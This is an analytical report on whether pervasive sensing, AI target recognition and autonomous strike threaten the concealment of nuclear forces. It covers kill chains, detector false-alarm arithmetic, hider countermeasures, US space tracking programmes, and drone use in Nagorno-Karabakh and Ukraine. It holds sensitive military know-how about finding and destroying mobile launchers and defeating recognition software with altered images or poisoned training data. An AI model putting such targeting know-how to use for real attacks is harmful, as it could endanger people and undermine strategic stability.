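# Pervasive Sensing, Autonomous Strike and the Stability of Deterrence

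## Why does nuclear deterrence depend on some weapons staying hidden?

Nuclear deterrence prevents an attack by threatening a nuclear response that would do the attacker more harm than it could hope to gain. The threat works only if enough nuclear weapons would survive an enemy's attempt to destroy them. Since around 1960, the surest way to protect them has been to hide some of them on submarines in the deep ocean or on trucks in forests and mountains. Satellites, drones and the software that sorts their data now make military equipment of any kind harder to hide, so it is uncertain whether states can keep hiding nuclear weapons.

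Two imaginary states, Northland and Southland, have 100 nuclear missiles each and are quarrelling over a strait. If Northland attacks Southland's missiles before Southland has used them, that is a first strike. Targeting an opponent's nuclear weapons and command system, rather than its cities, is called counterforce. The usual motive is damage limitation, since a missile that Northland destroys on the ground can't land on Northland. If the strike destroys 90 missiles, Southland has ten left. If Southland can still fire them, and ten nuclear explosions are more than Northland's leaders could accept, then Southland has a second-strike capability and Northland had no good reason to attack. Survivability is the likelihood that enough of a force will be left after such an attack. Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict, such as from ramming patrol boats to air strikes,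 and perhaps to nuclear use.

Missile counts reveal little about who deters whom, but people took more than a decade to recognize this. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) disagreed with a journalist who thought that ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter a Russia with ten thousand missiles. He replied that even if the ten bombers were at ten separate sites, in shelters that could survive at the edge of a bomb crater, the chance of one surviving the attack directed at it would be about one in a million.

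*Strategic Stability* (Colby and Gerson, 2013) describes how the US Air Force of the early 1950s planned to fly its bombers to overseas bases in a crisis and load them with bombs there. The bases were within Soviet range, and the planes stood close together beside the fuel tanks. By one calculation, 120 atomic bombs could destroy 75 to 85 percent of the B-47s sent there. In 1953 the Soviet Union had about that many, while the United States had 1,169. President Eisenhower's answer was to get the bombers into the air at the first sign of hostile action, because a force that stayed on the ground "might never get off".

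Surviving an attack is only one of the hurdles that Wohlstetter listed for a retaliatory force. The force must also operate safely and affordably in peacetime, receive an order to fire, reach enemy territory, get through the defences and destroy its targets despite shelters and evacuation. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that a state could undermine a rival's second strike by destroying the arsenal, disabling the command network or building missile defences good enough to stop the missiles fired in return. Hiding the weapons directly helps protect the arsenal, but it does much less to keep the command network working or to get missiles past defences.

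### What "stability" means

When a country must fire its nuclear weapons early or lose them, both sides are in danger. If Southland fears a strike, it has a reason to fire first, and Northland, knowing this, has a reason to fire even sooner. Crisis stability means that neither side in a crisis gains by striking first. Each side therefore has an interest in the other's weapons being safe from attack, which is counterintuitive. When US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told the Senate he was pleased that the Soviets were building invulnerable forces, some senators asked why he didn't prefer an enemy that was vulnerable to attack.

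The related phrase "strategic stability" causes much confusion because it has several meanings. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, lists three from the American arms control negotiator Edward Warner. The narrowest combines crisis stability with arms race stability, which means that states have no incentive to build up their nuclear forces. A broader meaning is that nuclear-armed states are not fighting each other, and the broadest is that they live in peace and harmony. The definition is still disputed. PIR Center's *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025) starts from the narrow one, while New Paradigms Forum's *Restoring Strategic Stability in the Euro-Atlantic Area* argues for a wide one, in which nuclear-armed adversaries have no incentive to attack each other at all.

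One of these conditions can hold while another fails. Two states could build hundreds of missiles while neither could hope to disarm the other, and they would then have an arms race without crisis instability. In May 2025 India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that analysts believe have nuclear missions. This was plainly a failure of stability in the broad sense, yet Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, judge that both governments took deliberate steps to keep the fighting conventional.

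The narrow sense is the useful one for judging sensors and weapons, though critics have long objected that leaders don't go to war because of the technical characteristics of their missiles. Acton accepts this but replies that once relations have broken down for some other reason, it matters a great deal whether anyone feels pressure to fire first. He adds that a frightened state would more likely use a few weapons to scare its opponent into backing down than attempt an all-out disarming strike.

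### Hardening, concealment and redundancy

Military planners protect nuclear forces in three ways, which Lieber and Press, in *The New Era of Nuclear Arsenal Vulnerability*, call hardening, concealment and redundancy. Hardening puts concrete, steel or rock between the weapon and the blast. Concealment keeps the attacker from knowing where to aim. Redundancy means having more weapons, types of weapon, bases and communication links than the attacker can deal with at once.

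A silo, an underground tube that holds a single missile, relies on hardening to survive an attack. It can't move and any serious opponent knows where it is, so its survival depends on how close the incoming warhead lands. Having many silos adds redundancy. A mobile launcher, the truck that carries, raises and fires a missile, is easier to destroy, so it relies on moving and hiding, though it may have a hardened shelter at its garrison. Missile submarines are the best hidden, because seawater blocks radar and they can stay submerged for months. But they are expensive and therefore few, and they aren't hidden in port. Bombers need airfields, so during an alert their crews disperse them to other bases or keep them flying. In 2025 Ukrainian drones damaged several of Russia's long-range bombers, and Kristensen and Korda estimate that about 60 remain in the fleet, down from around 67.

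Hardening missile silos protects them much less than it used to. Lieber and Press estimate that in 1985 the largest warhead on the best American land-based missile had a 54 percent chance of destroying a Soviet silo. If two were fired at each of 200 silos, about 21 percent (0.46 × 0.46), or 42 silos, would survive. The chance per warhead is now roughly 75 percent for a land-based missile and 80 percent for the most effective submarine warhead, and they calculate that a comparable strike in 2018 could have destroyed all 200. Two shots at 80 percent would still leave eight silos standing, so the result presumably also depends on other improvements they describe, such as reassigning a failed missile's target to a reserve missile within minutes. They stress that these are model results, which leave out the quality of the attacker's intelligence and the possibility that the defender fires before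 the warheads arrive. Still, it seems clear that silos have become easier to destroy, which makes concealment more important.

Concealment protects a force by making an attacker unsure of destroying every weapon. Suppose Southland has 20 launchers hidden in its forests, and Northland has a 95 percent chance of finding and destroying each one. If the 20 hunts are independent, the chance of destroying all the launchers is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent, so at least one would probably survive even this extraordinarily good search. But the hunts may not be independent. A broken radio code, for example, could expose every launcher on the same afternoon.

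### Where the nuclear-armed states keep their weapons

The figures below are 2026 estimates by Kristensen and Korda, except for the split of Russia's long-range missiles between silos and trucks, which comes from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026). The warhead totals for Russia and the United States include shorter-range weapons (about 1,800 Russian and 200 American), but the other columns in those two rows count only long-range forces.

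| State | Usable warheads | Silos | Mobile launchers | Missile submarines | Nuclear-assigned aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 126 | 198 | 13 | 60 |
| United States | 3,700 | 400 | 0 | 14 | 65 |
| China | 620 | 343 | 132 long-range, about 100 shorter-range | 6 | 20 |
| France | 290 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 50 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| India | 190 | 0 | 88 | 3 | 48 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 0 | 126 | 0 | 36 |
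| Israel | 90 | Undeclared | Undeclared | 0 | 50 |
| North Korea | 60 | Uncertain | Uncertain | 0 | Uncertain |

Britain's deterrent depends entirely on concealment because submarines are its only way of delivering nuclear weapons. It keeps one at sea at a time, carrying about 40 warheads. France relies on submarines almost as heavily, assigning them 240 of its 290 warheads. The United States has about 970 of its roughly 1,670 deployed long-range warheads on submarines and none on truck-mounted missiles. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, explained on 80,000 Hours that Americans would not tolerate nuclear missiles being driven around their cities.

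Russia keeps about three in five of its long-range land-based launchers on trucks. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators of the New START treaty, gives the reasons in *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021): Russia and China are land powers with less of a naval tradition, Russia has vast forests to hide them in, and sending a launch order to a truck is much simpler than sending one to a submerged submarine.

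China's dependence on hidden weapons is harder to judge. It has dug hundreds of new silos, but Kristensen and Korda assign only 150 warheads to the 320 launchers in the new fields, compared with 288 for its mobile missiles. India and Pakistan depend on mobile missiles and aircraft, and India has begun to send a submarine on occasional patrols. North Korea depends mainly on mobile missiles. Israel, which does not acknowledge its arsenal, has about 50 land-based missiles and five diesel-electric submarines that may carry nuclear cruise missiles.

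Launcher counts can mislead, because several of these states don't keep warheads on their missiles. China may have only about 34 warheads deployed, and Pakistan stores all its warheads separately. To hide such a force in a crisis, a government must first take the warheads out of storage and send the launchers into the field. Acton points out that this dispersal makes the weapons safer but also sends an escalatory signal, which the government may not want.

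### Pervasive sensing and autonomous strike

Pervasive sensing is observation by many linked sensors that leaves few places or times unwatched. Lieber and Press attribute it to several trends. Sensors are carried on more kinds of platform, collect more kinds of signal, watch one place for longer, detect smaller objects and transmit their data almost immediately. The first American spy satellites could make out objects about 25 feet across and dropped their film to earth in canisters. Commercial satellites can now make out objects about one foot across. For finding mobile launchers, longer observation is probably the most important of these trends, because a launcher may move after a single photograph is taken.

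An attacker that detects a launcher still has to destroy it. The kill chain is the sequence of steps from detecting a target to destroying it and checking the result, and several of these steps can use autonomy. Autonomous strike, which can involve very different machines, means an attack in which the weapon finds, selects or follows its target without continuous human control.

With terminal guidance, a person picks out a particular truck and software steers the drone into it during the last seconds, perhaps because jamming has cut the radio link. With target selection, a person sets an area, a time limit and a type of target, and the weapon searches the area and chooses which truck to hit, which may be a decoy or a civilian one. With an automated decision to attack, software also determines when to attack, and no person orders that particular attack.

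Evidence for one of these degrees of autonomy does not establish another, because an army can use thousands of drones with terminal guidance and still leave every decision to attack to its officers. Perry World House (2026) observes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons on its own, though they have made no formal commitment to renounce one. Kristensen and Korda think AI is used in nuclear command systems mainly for support work such as maintenance, training and routine monitoring.

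### Three claims that need separate tests

Much of the alarm about these technologies combines three claims: weapons are rapidly becoming harder to hide, retaliatory forces are becoming vulnerable, and leaders have less time to decide. Gottemoeller makes all three in *The Standstill Conundrum*, where she expects sensors and data analysis to expose mobile missiles and submarines within 20 or 25 years. The major nuclear powers would then be unable to count on retaliation and would have to keep their forces on high alert. Lieber and Press are more pessimistic about the present, but they expect rich states to remain able to protect their arsenals while weaker ones struggle.

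Each claim could be true without the others. Suppose Northland can watch every Southland launcher all day, but its missiles take 25 minutes to arrive. A truck moving at 40 kilometres an hour covers almost 17 kilometres in that time. Unless Northland can redirect its warheads in flight, many will land on empty road, and Southland's force will survive even though its launchers are no longer hidden.

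Suppose Southland has only missiles in silos, which it never hid. If Northland's warheads become accurate enough to destroy the silos, Southland loses its second strike, even if Northland can see no more than before.

Decision time can also shrink while the weapons stay hidden. Northland might station missile submarines just off Southland's coast, cutting the warning of an attack on the capital from half an hour to ten minutes. Southland's trucks are as well hidden as before, and enough of them would survive to retaliate. But its leaders have a third of the time to decide whether to launch on warning, which means firing their missiles on sensor evidence before the incoming warheads land.

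## How do sensors and software find a target that moves and hides?

A mobile launcher is safe only while the enemy can't find and track it. An attacker has to complete a series of steps, called a kill chain, before the launcher moves on. The US military's version is find, fix, track, target, engage and assess (F2T2EA). Finding means noticing a possible launcher, fixing means establishing what and where it is, and tracking means following it as it moves. Targeting means choosing a weapon and getting permission to use it, engaging means attacking, and assessing means checking whether the attack worked.

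If the six steps were independent and each succeeded 90 percent of the time, all six would succeed together only about 53 percent of the time (0.9^6). The hider needs to defeat only one step, and can choose the weakest.

### From one shelter to the next

Suppose a Southland launcher leaves a tunnel, drives for an hour, parks, fires its missile and drives into a different tunnel.

Satellites cannot see the truck inside the tunnel, but optical satellites can photograph the entrance, fresh tyre marks and the support vehicles that gather before a move. Intercepted radio messages or an informant may reveal that the unit is about to leave. *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (Li, 2007) suggests that spies, monitored communications and satellite photographs taken during maintenance could all give away a Chinese missile's position. Northland can use such clues to decide where to look first.

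Once the truck is on the road, optical satellites can photograph it only in daylight and clear weather. Infrared sensors work at night, but heavy cloud blocks them too. Radar satellites can see at night and through cloud and rain because they illuminate the ground with their own radio waves.

Satellite radar can work in two modes. For imaging, the satellite collects echoes from many points along its orbit, and a computer combines them into one picture as sharp as a much larger antenna could produce. This works well for a parked truck. For moving targets, the radar relies on the Doppler effect: an echo from a truck that is approaching or receding comes back at a slightly different frequency. The computer discards echoes whose frequency hasn't changed, leaving the moving vehicles. A truck disappears from this display if it stops, and may disappear if it drives across the beam instead of along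 it. The display also shows each vehicle as little more than a moving dot, so a missile launcher can look the same as a petrol tanker.

A radar satellite also needs a clear line of sight. Li examined a constellation of 21 radar satellites that the United States was then considering. Each could have watched a given spot for about 13 minutes at a time, much of it from a low angle. He estimated that a satellite would have about a one in four chance of detecting a launcher on a street beside three-storey buildings or on a road between steep hills. On a road lined with spreading trees, the chance was almost zero. These are rough estimates for a few sample roads, but they show that buildings, hills and trees can hide a launcher even when a satellite is above the horizon.

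Drones fly much lower and can circle for hours, so they are better at confirming what a suspicious vehicle is. But they have to reach the area, and air defences can shoot them down. Microphones, vibration sensors and roadside cameras work under trees and cloud, but only where somebody has managed to install them. A radio or mobile phone in the truck can reveal the truck's position in any weather, unless the crew keep these devices switched off.

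Tracking is harder than finding, because one sensor must hand the truck over to the next without confusing it with nearby vehicles. Under the plan for an American radar project that Congress ended in 2000, when a vehicle reached a junction, the computer would place a possible track on every road out of it. If the vehicle disappeared, the computer would mark that spot as a likely hiding place. Each junction the truck passes unseen therefore adds more places to search.

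When the truck parks to fire, it disappears from the moving-target display, and imaging radar, an optical satellite or a drone has to take over. In one Chinese exercise that Li cites, the crew needed about half an hour to prepare the launch. Infrared warning satellites can easily detect the hot exhaust from the launch, but by then the missile has gone. Destroying the empty truck is still useful in a long conventional war, because it stops the crew from reloading and firing again. Forces hunting Iranian launchers had reason to hope for this benefit. Destroying the truck helps much less against a nuclear force, because the first missile may be the one that matters.

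If Northland hits something, it must then work out what it hit. A decoy can burn much like a launcher, and a photograph of the wreckage may not show which it was. An attacker that needs to destroy all of Southland's launchers can tolerate few doubtful cases.

### What AI adds

Satellites and drones collect far more pictures than people can examine, so the most obvious use of AI is to recognize objects in them. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that around the end of 2024, software on Ukrainian drones recognized targets at an average of 1 kilometre in combat, up from 300 metres earlier. The software could also pick out some decoys and camouflaged vehicles that fool the human eye. Its developers had to keep retraining it because the Russians kept changing how they hid.

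Opponents can also attack the software directly. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, warn that carefully altered images can make a recognition system misidentify what it sees with high confidence, and that an enemy who tampers with the training data can train it to make mistakes. A nuclear-armed state also has good reason to keep its real launchers out of anyone's training data.

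AI can combine sources that are weak on their own. *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (Bracken, 2020) calls each contact between a sensor and a target a "touchpoint". Touchpoints were rare during the Cold War because satellites passed over only occasionally and agents seldom reported. A hunter today might combine drone video, phone tracking, security cameras, hacked computers and satellite images. Bracken expects the gain to come from using many touchpoints together, with AI aiming the sensors and finding the target in the data, rather than from a breakthrough in any one source. Ukraine already does something like this at short range. CSIS describes a shared battlefield picture that draws on drone video, an acoustic network called Zvook, and a program called Griselda that analyses group chats and intercepted Russian messages.

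Software can also learn how a target usually behaves. *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (Bracken, 2026) illustrates this with the phone apps that American drivers can use to get a discount on car insurance. The insurer can tell from speed, acceleration and routes whether a parent or a teenager is driving. A military hunting a launcher might similarly learn that a fuel truck and two escort vehicles leave a certain base a few hours before the launcher does. Bracken concludes that AI and other new technologies have made it possible to track mobile targets, which nobody could do reliably until recently.

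The analogy explains the method but understates how hard it is to find a launcher. The insurer's customer agreed to carry the sensor and drives most days, so the company gets a continuous record of a known driver. Launcher crews avoid carrying such an app if they can, may leave their garrison only a few times a year, and can deliberately change their habits.

Knowing the launchers' habits is most useful for deciding where to point the next sensor. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nuclear Stability and the Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2016) compares this to Uber, which sends cars to the parts of a city it expects to be busy. Northland could send its drones to the valleys where launchers are most likely to be, leaving far fewer vehicles to check. If the prediction is wrong, though, the drones will all be searching the wrong valleys.

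Horowitz and his co-authors are more cautious than Bracken. They accept that machine learning could in principle help to locate and follow launchers, but point out that a disarming strike needs their locations in real time, so even a very good reconstruction of where they were yesterday is of little use. Whether AI can provide current locations depends largely on how many false alarms it raises and how long the gaps between observations are.

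### Why a good detector can be wrong most of the time

Suppose that 50 launchers are on the roads among 200,000 vehicles of similar size and shape. Northland's software flags 95 percent of the launchers and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other vehicles. Northland therefore gets 47 or 48 correct alerts and about 2,000 false ones. Despite the software's low error rates, only about 2 percent of its alerts are for launchers.

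If Northland cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.01 percent, the false alerts fall to 20 and about 70 percent of all alerts are correct. It could do this by using two different sensors and counting only the vehicles that both flag. If each has a 1 percent false-alarm rate and their errors are independent, both will wrongly flag the same vehicle only 0.01 percent of the time. But Northland will also miss more real targets than it would with either sensor alone, because both sensors have to detect them.

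| Detection rule | Launchers flagged | Launchers missed | False alerts | Alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor, 1% false alarms | 47.5 | 2.5 | 2,000 | 2% |
| One sensor, 0.01% false alarms | 47.5 | 2.5 | 20 | 70% |
| Two sensors, both must agree | 45 | 5 | 20 | 69% |
| Two sensors, either is enough | 49.9 | 0.1 | 3,980 | 1% |

The last two rows show the attacker's dilemma. If Northland counts only vehicles that both sensors flag, it gets a list short enough to act on but misses five launchers, which may be enough for Southland to retaliate. If it counts every vehicle that either sensor flags, it misses almost no launchers but has nearly 4,000 trucks to sort through. In practice, the sensors' errors won't be fully independent, since a long, heavy tanker may look like a launcher to both a camera and a radar.

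These figures are for one scan of the country. Each new scan produces new false alerts unless the software can recognize vehicles it has already cleared, which requires tracking ordinary trucks as well as launchers.

### How quickly a sighting goes stale

False alerts also take time to check. If a drone needs ten minutes per alert, 50 drones need almost seven hours to check the roughly 2,000 alerts in the first row of the table. They could check the 67 or 68 alerts in the second row in about 20 minutes.

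Even 20 minutes unseen is a long time when the target can drive. After 15 minutes, a vehicle moving at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within a radius of 10 kilometres, an area of about 314 square kilometres. After 90 minutes, the radius is 60 kilometres and the area about 11,300 square kilometres. The area grows with the square of the time, so a gap six times as long makes it 36 times as large.

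A heavy truck mostly has to stay on roads, which reduces both figures. Li used an average of 0.17 kilometres of standard road per square kilometre for China. At that density, the smaller circle holds about 53 kilometres of road and the larger one about 1,900. Bends reduce the search further, because a truck that drives 10 kilometres along a winding road ends up less than 10 kilometres from where it started.

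An attacker can tolerate more uncertainty about the truck's position with a nuclear weapon than with a conventional one. A conventional missile has to land very close to the truck, so 53 kilometres of road is far too much. Li used a figure from American nuclear planning, which is that a 100-kiloton warhead destroys a typical mobile launcher within about 2.9 kilometres. He calculated that eight warheads would cover the roads a launcher could reach by driving at 40 kilometres an hour for 14 minutes, the time a submarine's missile might take to arrive. Where the roads are dense, it would take 16. By the same method, a 90-minute gap in tracking would require more than 300 warheads for a single truck. A large nuclear power could therefore make up for a short gap with extra warheads, but not for a long one.

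### When the radio link fails

A target can also escape in the last few seconds of an attack. As a small attack drone descends, hills and buildings block its live video signal and enemy jammers overwhelm it, so the operator can no longer see to steer.

Terminal guidance avoids this problem because a camera and a small computer on the drone lock on to the operator's chosen target before the link fails. CSIS reports that this raised the share of Ukrainian drones that reached their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, and that units needed one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The figures come from interviews with Ukrainian officers and with manufacturers, who have an interest in the product, and a hit meant landing within a reasonable distance of the target. Still, the effect seems too large to be only exaggeration.

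CSIS found no weapons in Ukraine at that time that could complete a mission on their own in unpredictable conditions, and people still made the decisions to attack. Guided drones were also rare, with 10,000 being purchased in 2024, compared with nearly two million drones built.

A weapon that could search for its own target would be more useful for hunting launchers, because it would only need to reach the right area. Northland could fire at a 15-minute-old sighting and let the weapon search the 53 kilometres of road. But the weapon would have the same false-alarm problem as any other detector, and nobody would check the alert before it attacked.

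### What the hider can do

Bracken describes hiding and finding as systems that evolve together, with each improvement on one side prompting a response from the other. Most of the hider's countermeasures lengthen the gaps between sightings or add false targets, and all of them have drawbacks.

Tunnels block every sensor that depends on a line of sight. They are also fixed and expensive, and a truck can leave only by the entrances. An opponent can map the entrances in peacetime, watch them in a crisis and try to block them in a war. Camouflage is cheaper and can go anywhere. Nets can disguise a parked truck's heat as well as its shape, so the opponent needs to use several kinds of sensor and compare pictures of the same place over time, which can reveal a net over a clearing that was empty a week earlier.

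Decoys help the hider by raising the share of false alarms. If Southland builds 200 convincing dummies for its 50 launchers, only one in five of the objects that the software flags will be a real launcher, even if it never mistakes an ordinary truck for one. The finder can look for things the dummies lack, such as crews, guards, fuel deliveries and radio traffic. Southland can fake these too, but the decoys would then no longer be cheap.

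Keeping a launcher's exposure short depends on timing its moves well. Li recommended that China occasionally move a few missiles to new hiding places in peacetime, in cloudy weather and without their warheads, instead of sending the whole force out in a crisis. This avoids alarming an opponent at the worst moment. The side searching for the missiles can respond with more radar satellites, which can image through cloud and leave fewer gaps in coverage for launchers to move in. A launcher that seldom moves also gives a slow search more time to find it.

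A crew that keeps radio silence gives the finder no signal to intercept. The crew can still listen for orders, but their commanders can't be sure where they are or whether they are still alive. Jamming can blind a radar or cut the link between a drone and its operator, but a jammer transmits a strong signal that the finder can use to locate it. On-board guidance has already made cutting the link much less useful.

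Attacks on satellites would damage the whole system at once. Greenwood (2026), in *SpaceX Launches US Spy Satellites Amid Growing China Space Threat*, reports that in late October 2026 China fired a weapon from a satellite at a missile launched from the ground. It is unclear whether the weapon hit, but it is believed to belong to a system that could also attack other satellites. The United States is responding by putting up hundreds of small satellites alongside the larger ones, so that losing several leaves only small gaps in coverage.

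None of these measures helps much against an insider or a hacker. Bracken stresses that a disloyal officer or a hacked computer could reveal a missile force's plans or disrupt its command system.

### Tracking vehicles from orbit in 2025 and 2026

For decades the United States tracked moving vehicles mainly with radar on aircraft, which have to fly fairly near the target. The US Air Force has retired its main aircraft for the job, JSTARS, and the Space Force is moving the work to satellites. The first satellites dedicated to tracking ground targets were due in 2028, according to Breaking Defense's *Space Force launching sats to ‘enable’ GMTI ahead of mission-dedicated birds* (2025). In August 2025 Lieutenant General DeAnna Burt announced that the first "actual" satellites for the task would go up within a year, but the Space Force corrected her a day later, saying that those satellites could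 help with tracking but were built mainly for other purposes.

The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, announced in May 2026 that its new network supports tracking moving ground targets and that it had hundreds of satellites in orbit. It carried out the network's sixteenth launch on 5 December and plans more until 2029.

The people who will use the data are only starting to organize. On 31 July 2026, the Space Force activated a squadron to track moving targets from space, according to Ayre (2026) in *Space Delta 7 Activates 77th Surveillance Squadron*. Its commander described an "unblinking, persistent eye" that hundreds of satellites would provide. But Ayre is a Space Force public affairs officer, and much of the announcement describes plans. The squadron was working from a temporary base and would have 45 posts in 2027 if Congress agreed.

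For fiscal year 2027, the Space Force asked for about $1 billion to buy satellites that track targets on the ground and another $1.06 billion for research on tracking moving targets, according to budget documents cited in Breaking Defense's *Space Force programs supporting Golden Dome see big FY27 budget boost* (2026). It also asked for about $7 billion to buy satellites that track aircraft. The technical details and any NRO funding are classified.

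In *Moving Target Indications from Space*, a discussion published by the Air & Space Forces Association, Dan Stewart ranks moving targets by how hard they are to track. Ships are the easiest because they are slow and the sea around them is mostly empty. Large vehicles on roads are harder, and aircraft are the hardest. A satellite network that can track warships may therefore still be unable to track trucks.

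The number of satellites needed depends on how often they must revisit a target, Major General Christopher Povak of the NRO said in Defense Daily's *Space GMTI Evolution Of U.S. Satellite Proliferation, NRO Official Says*. *Hide and Seek*, a doctoral thesis by MacDonald (2021), estimated that number by simulating radar constellations and nuclear attacks on mobile launchers. Tracking the launchers would take at least 50 satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars. MacDonald concluded that such systems were unlikely to threaten mobile missiles seriously, because cheap countermeasures would defeat them.

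The United States now has several times that many reconnaissance satellites in its new network, so numbers may no longer be the obstacle. The NRO has not disclosed how many carry a radar that can follow a moving truck. The visible budget is far below MacDonald's estimate, possibly because satellites have become much cheaper, the classified share is large, or the planned network is less capable than the one in the thesis.

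MacDonald's argument about countermeasures probably holds up better than the one about cost, but more satellites weaken it too. With hundreds overhead, one is more likely to have a steep view of the road, so hills and buildings hide less of it and a launcher has shorter gaps in which to move unseen. Thick tree cover and tunnels would protect a launcher almost as well as before.

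## Did drones end concealment in Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine?

Drones have made vehicles very hard to hide when they move or gather near the enemy. The evidence suggests that small groups of soldiers can still hide if they accept moving slowly and achieving less, although many observers concluded that armies no longer can. In autumn 2020 Azerbaijan used drones to help defeat Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh in 44 days, and it released videos of the exploding tanks and guns. Since 2022 Russia and Ukraine have flown large numbers of small drones over their front line, and these now cause most of the casualties there.

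### How Azerbaijan found its targets in 2020

Nagorno-Karabakh is a mountainous region inside Azerbaijan's recognized borders, but Armenian forces had held it since a war in the early 1990s. Azerbaijan attacked on 27 September 2020. Its best-known weapon was the Bayraktar TB2, a Turkish drone that fires small guided missiles from up to 8 kilometres away. Azerbaijan also had Israeli loitering munitions, which are small drones that circle an area, then dive into a target and explode. Operators flew the TB2s remotely, but some loitering munitions, such as the Harpy, can home in on a radar signal by themselves.

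Azerbaijan attacked the Armenian air defences first, using a trick described in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022). It had converted about sixty old Antonov An-2 light aircraft to fly without a pilot, and sent some towards Armenian positions as bait. When Armenian crews switched on their radars to engage the planes, the signals revealed the radars' positions. Azerbaijan then hit the radars with loitering munitions and radar-seeking missiles, and jammed others with Turkish equipment. After that, the TB2s could fly over the front and well behind it at little risk. Azerbaijan coordinated them with long-range artillery, and special forces behind the lines used lasers to mark targets that were hard to find from the air.

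Oryx (2020), a research team that catalogues military losses from photographs and videos, documented 1,676 lost Armenian vehicles and heavy weapons, against 243 Azerbaijani ones. It often also names the weapon responsible. The two middle columns below come from counting its individual entries for destroyed equipment, which don't always add up exactly to its totals.

| Type | Armenian losses | Of these, destroyed | Destroyed by TB2 | Destroyed by loitering munition | Azerbaijani losses |
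|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 255 | 146 | 85 | 13 | 62 |
| Infantry fighting vehicles | 82 | 32 | 13 | 2 | 72 |
| Towed guns | 250 | 138 | 131 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-propelled guns | 29 | 21 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Rocket launchers | 84 | 75 | 61 | 11 | 2 |
| Surface-to-air missile systems | 39 | 34 | 19 | 11 | 1 |
| Radars | 18 | 14 | 6 | 7 | 0 |

TB2s destroyed more than nine in ten of the towed guns, while loitering munitions destroyed more of the radars and the more capable air defences. Anti-tank missiles destroyed another 23 tanks. Capturing equipment requires ground troops, and Azerbaijani troops captured 796 Armenian items, almost half the total.

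Photographs probably exaggerate the share of losses caused by drones, because drones film their strikes and artillery shells don't. Hecht (2022), in *Drones in the Nagorno-Karabakh War*, compared Oryx's list of photographed losses with the total that President Ilham Aliyev announced after the war. The photographs covered nearly 60 percent of the equipment that Aliyev said his forces had destroyed, and drones had destroyed 75 percent of the photographed equipment. If Aliyev's total is accurate, drones destroyed almost 45 percent of the equipment he counted, and possibly more.

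That is a large share, but the daily rate was low. Hecht counts 563 certain drone kills, or about 13 a day, and the rate rises to only 22 a day if the 75 percent is applied to everything Aliyev claimed. Most of the targets were artillery, trucks and reserves behind the front, so Azerbaijani infantry still had to fight through the Armenian positions. At least 2,900 of them died, compared with almost 4,000 Armenians dead or missing.

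### Drones, old air defences or bad hiding?

Armenia was close to an ideal opponent for a drone force. Most of its air defences were Soviet designs from the 1960s and 1970s. According to Hecht, the short-range systems couldn't reach a TB2 firing from its maximum range, and the long-range ones were designed for bigger, faster aircraft and couldn't detect the drones. Only the modern Tor system was a real threat, and Armenia apparently had six. Air-defence units also shared little data, so one crew might detect a drone without being able to pass the target to a crew that could shoot it down.

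Calcara and colleagues compare this with Libya and Syria, where opponents shot down some of the same drones. Azerbaijan's drones also became less effective late in the war, once Armenia fielded Russian jamming equipment and newer missiles. This comparison is the best evidence that weak air defences mattered more than anything special about the drones. It isn't conclusive, because Armenia fielded too little of the new equipment, too late, to show what a proper defence would have achieved. Oryx documents the loss of only two TB2s in the war.

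The terrain helped Azerbaijan too. Mountains block radar beams and produce false echoes, which made the drones harder to detect. Most of the slopes also had no tall vegetation to conceal vehicles.

Analysts disagree about how much better concealment would have helped Armenian forces. Calcara and colleagues blame Armenian commanders for moving troops in large groups, in the open and in daylight, and for being slow to disperse once the danger was obvious. Hecht doubts that dispersal or camouflage would have saved them. Some strike videos show vehicles that crews had tried to conceal under nets or in small woods, but the drones' multispectral cameras detected them anyway. Dispersal does little against guided missiles aimed at individual vehicles, and an army that stays hidden can't bring up reinforcements or counterattack.

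The best evidence against Hecht's argument comes from Syria. In early 2020, Turkish forces near Idlib located Syrian soldiers by hacking their phones, then attacked them with drones and artillery. When the Syrians switched from phones to paper messages, the Turks quickly lost much of their advantage.

Hecht's last point seems right for an army that has to defend a front, but it applies much less to a nuclear missile unit. Armenian reserves had to drive towards the fighting to be useful, whereas a missile crew can do its job by sitting in a tunnel for most of a war and coming out once.

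Azerbaijan's victory in the most important battle of the war depended on concealment. About 400 Azerbaijani special forces walked for five days through forests and ravines to reach the hilltop city of Shusha without alerting its defenders. Fog then kept drones from contributing, which left around 2,000 Armenian troops free to use their tanks. The Azerbaijanis took the city in close street fighting with rocket-propelled grenades, anti-tank missiles and artillery support. Armenia accepted defeat soon afterwards.

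### Did the drones tempt Azerbaijan to attack?

Azerbaijan had wanted the territory back for a quarter of a century, so drones did not create its motive, but they may have affected when it attacked. It had used loitering munitions in skirmishes since 2016, and after a skirmish in July 2020 an Armenian major general boasted that his army had destroyed more than a dozen of them. Hecht notes that Azerbaijan changed only one thing between that skirmish and the war two months later: it added the TB2 drone. But by then it was also spending more than three times as much as Armenia on defence, $2.2 billion against $638 million, and it had Turkey's help. Nobody can tell from this one case whether Azerbaijan would have attacked without its advantage in finding targets.

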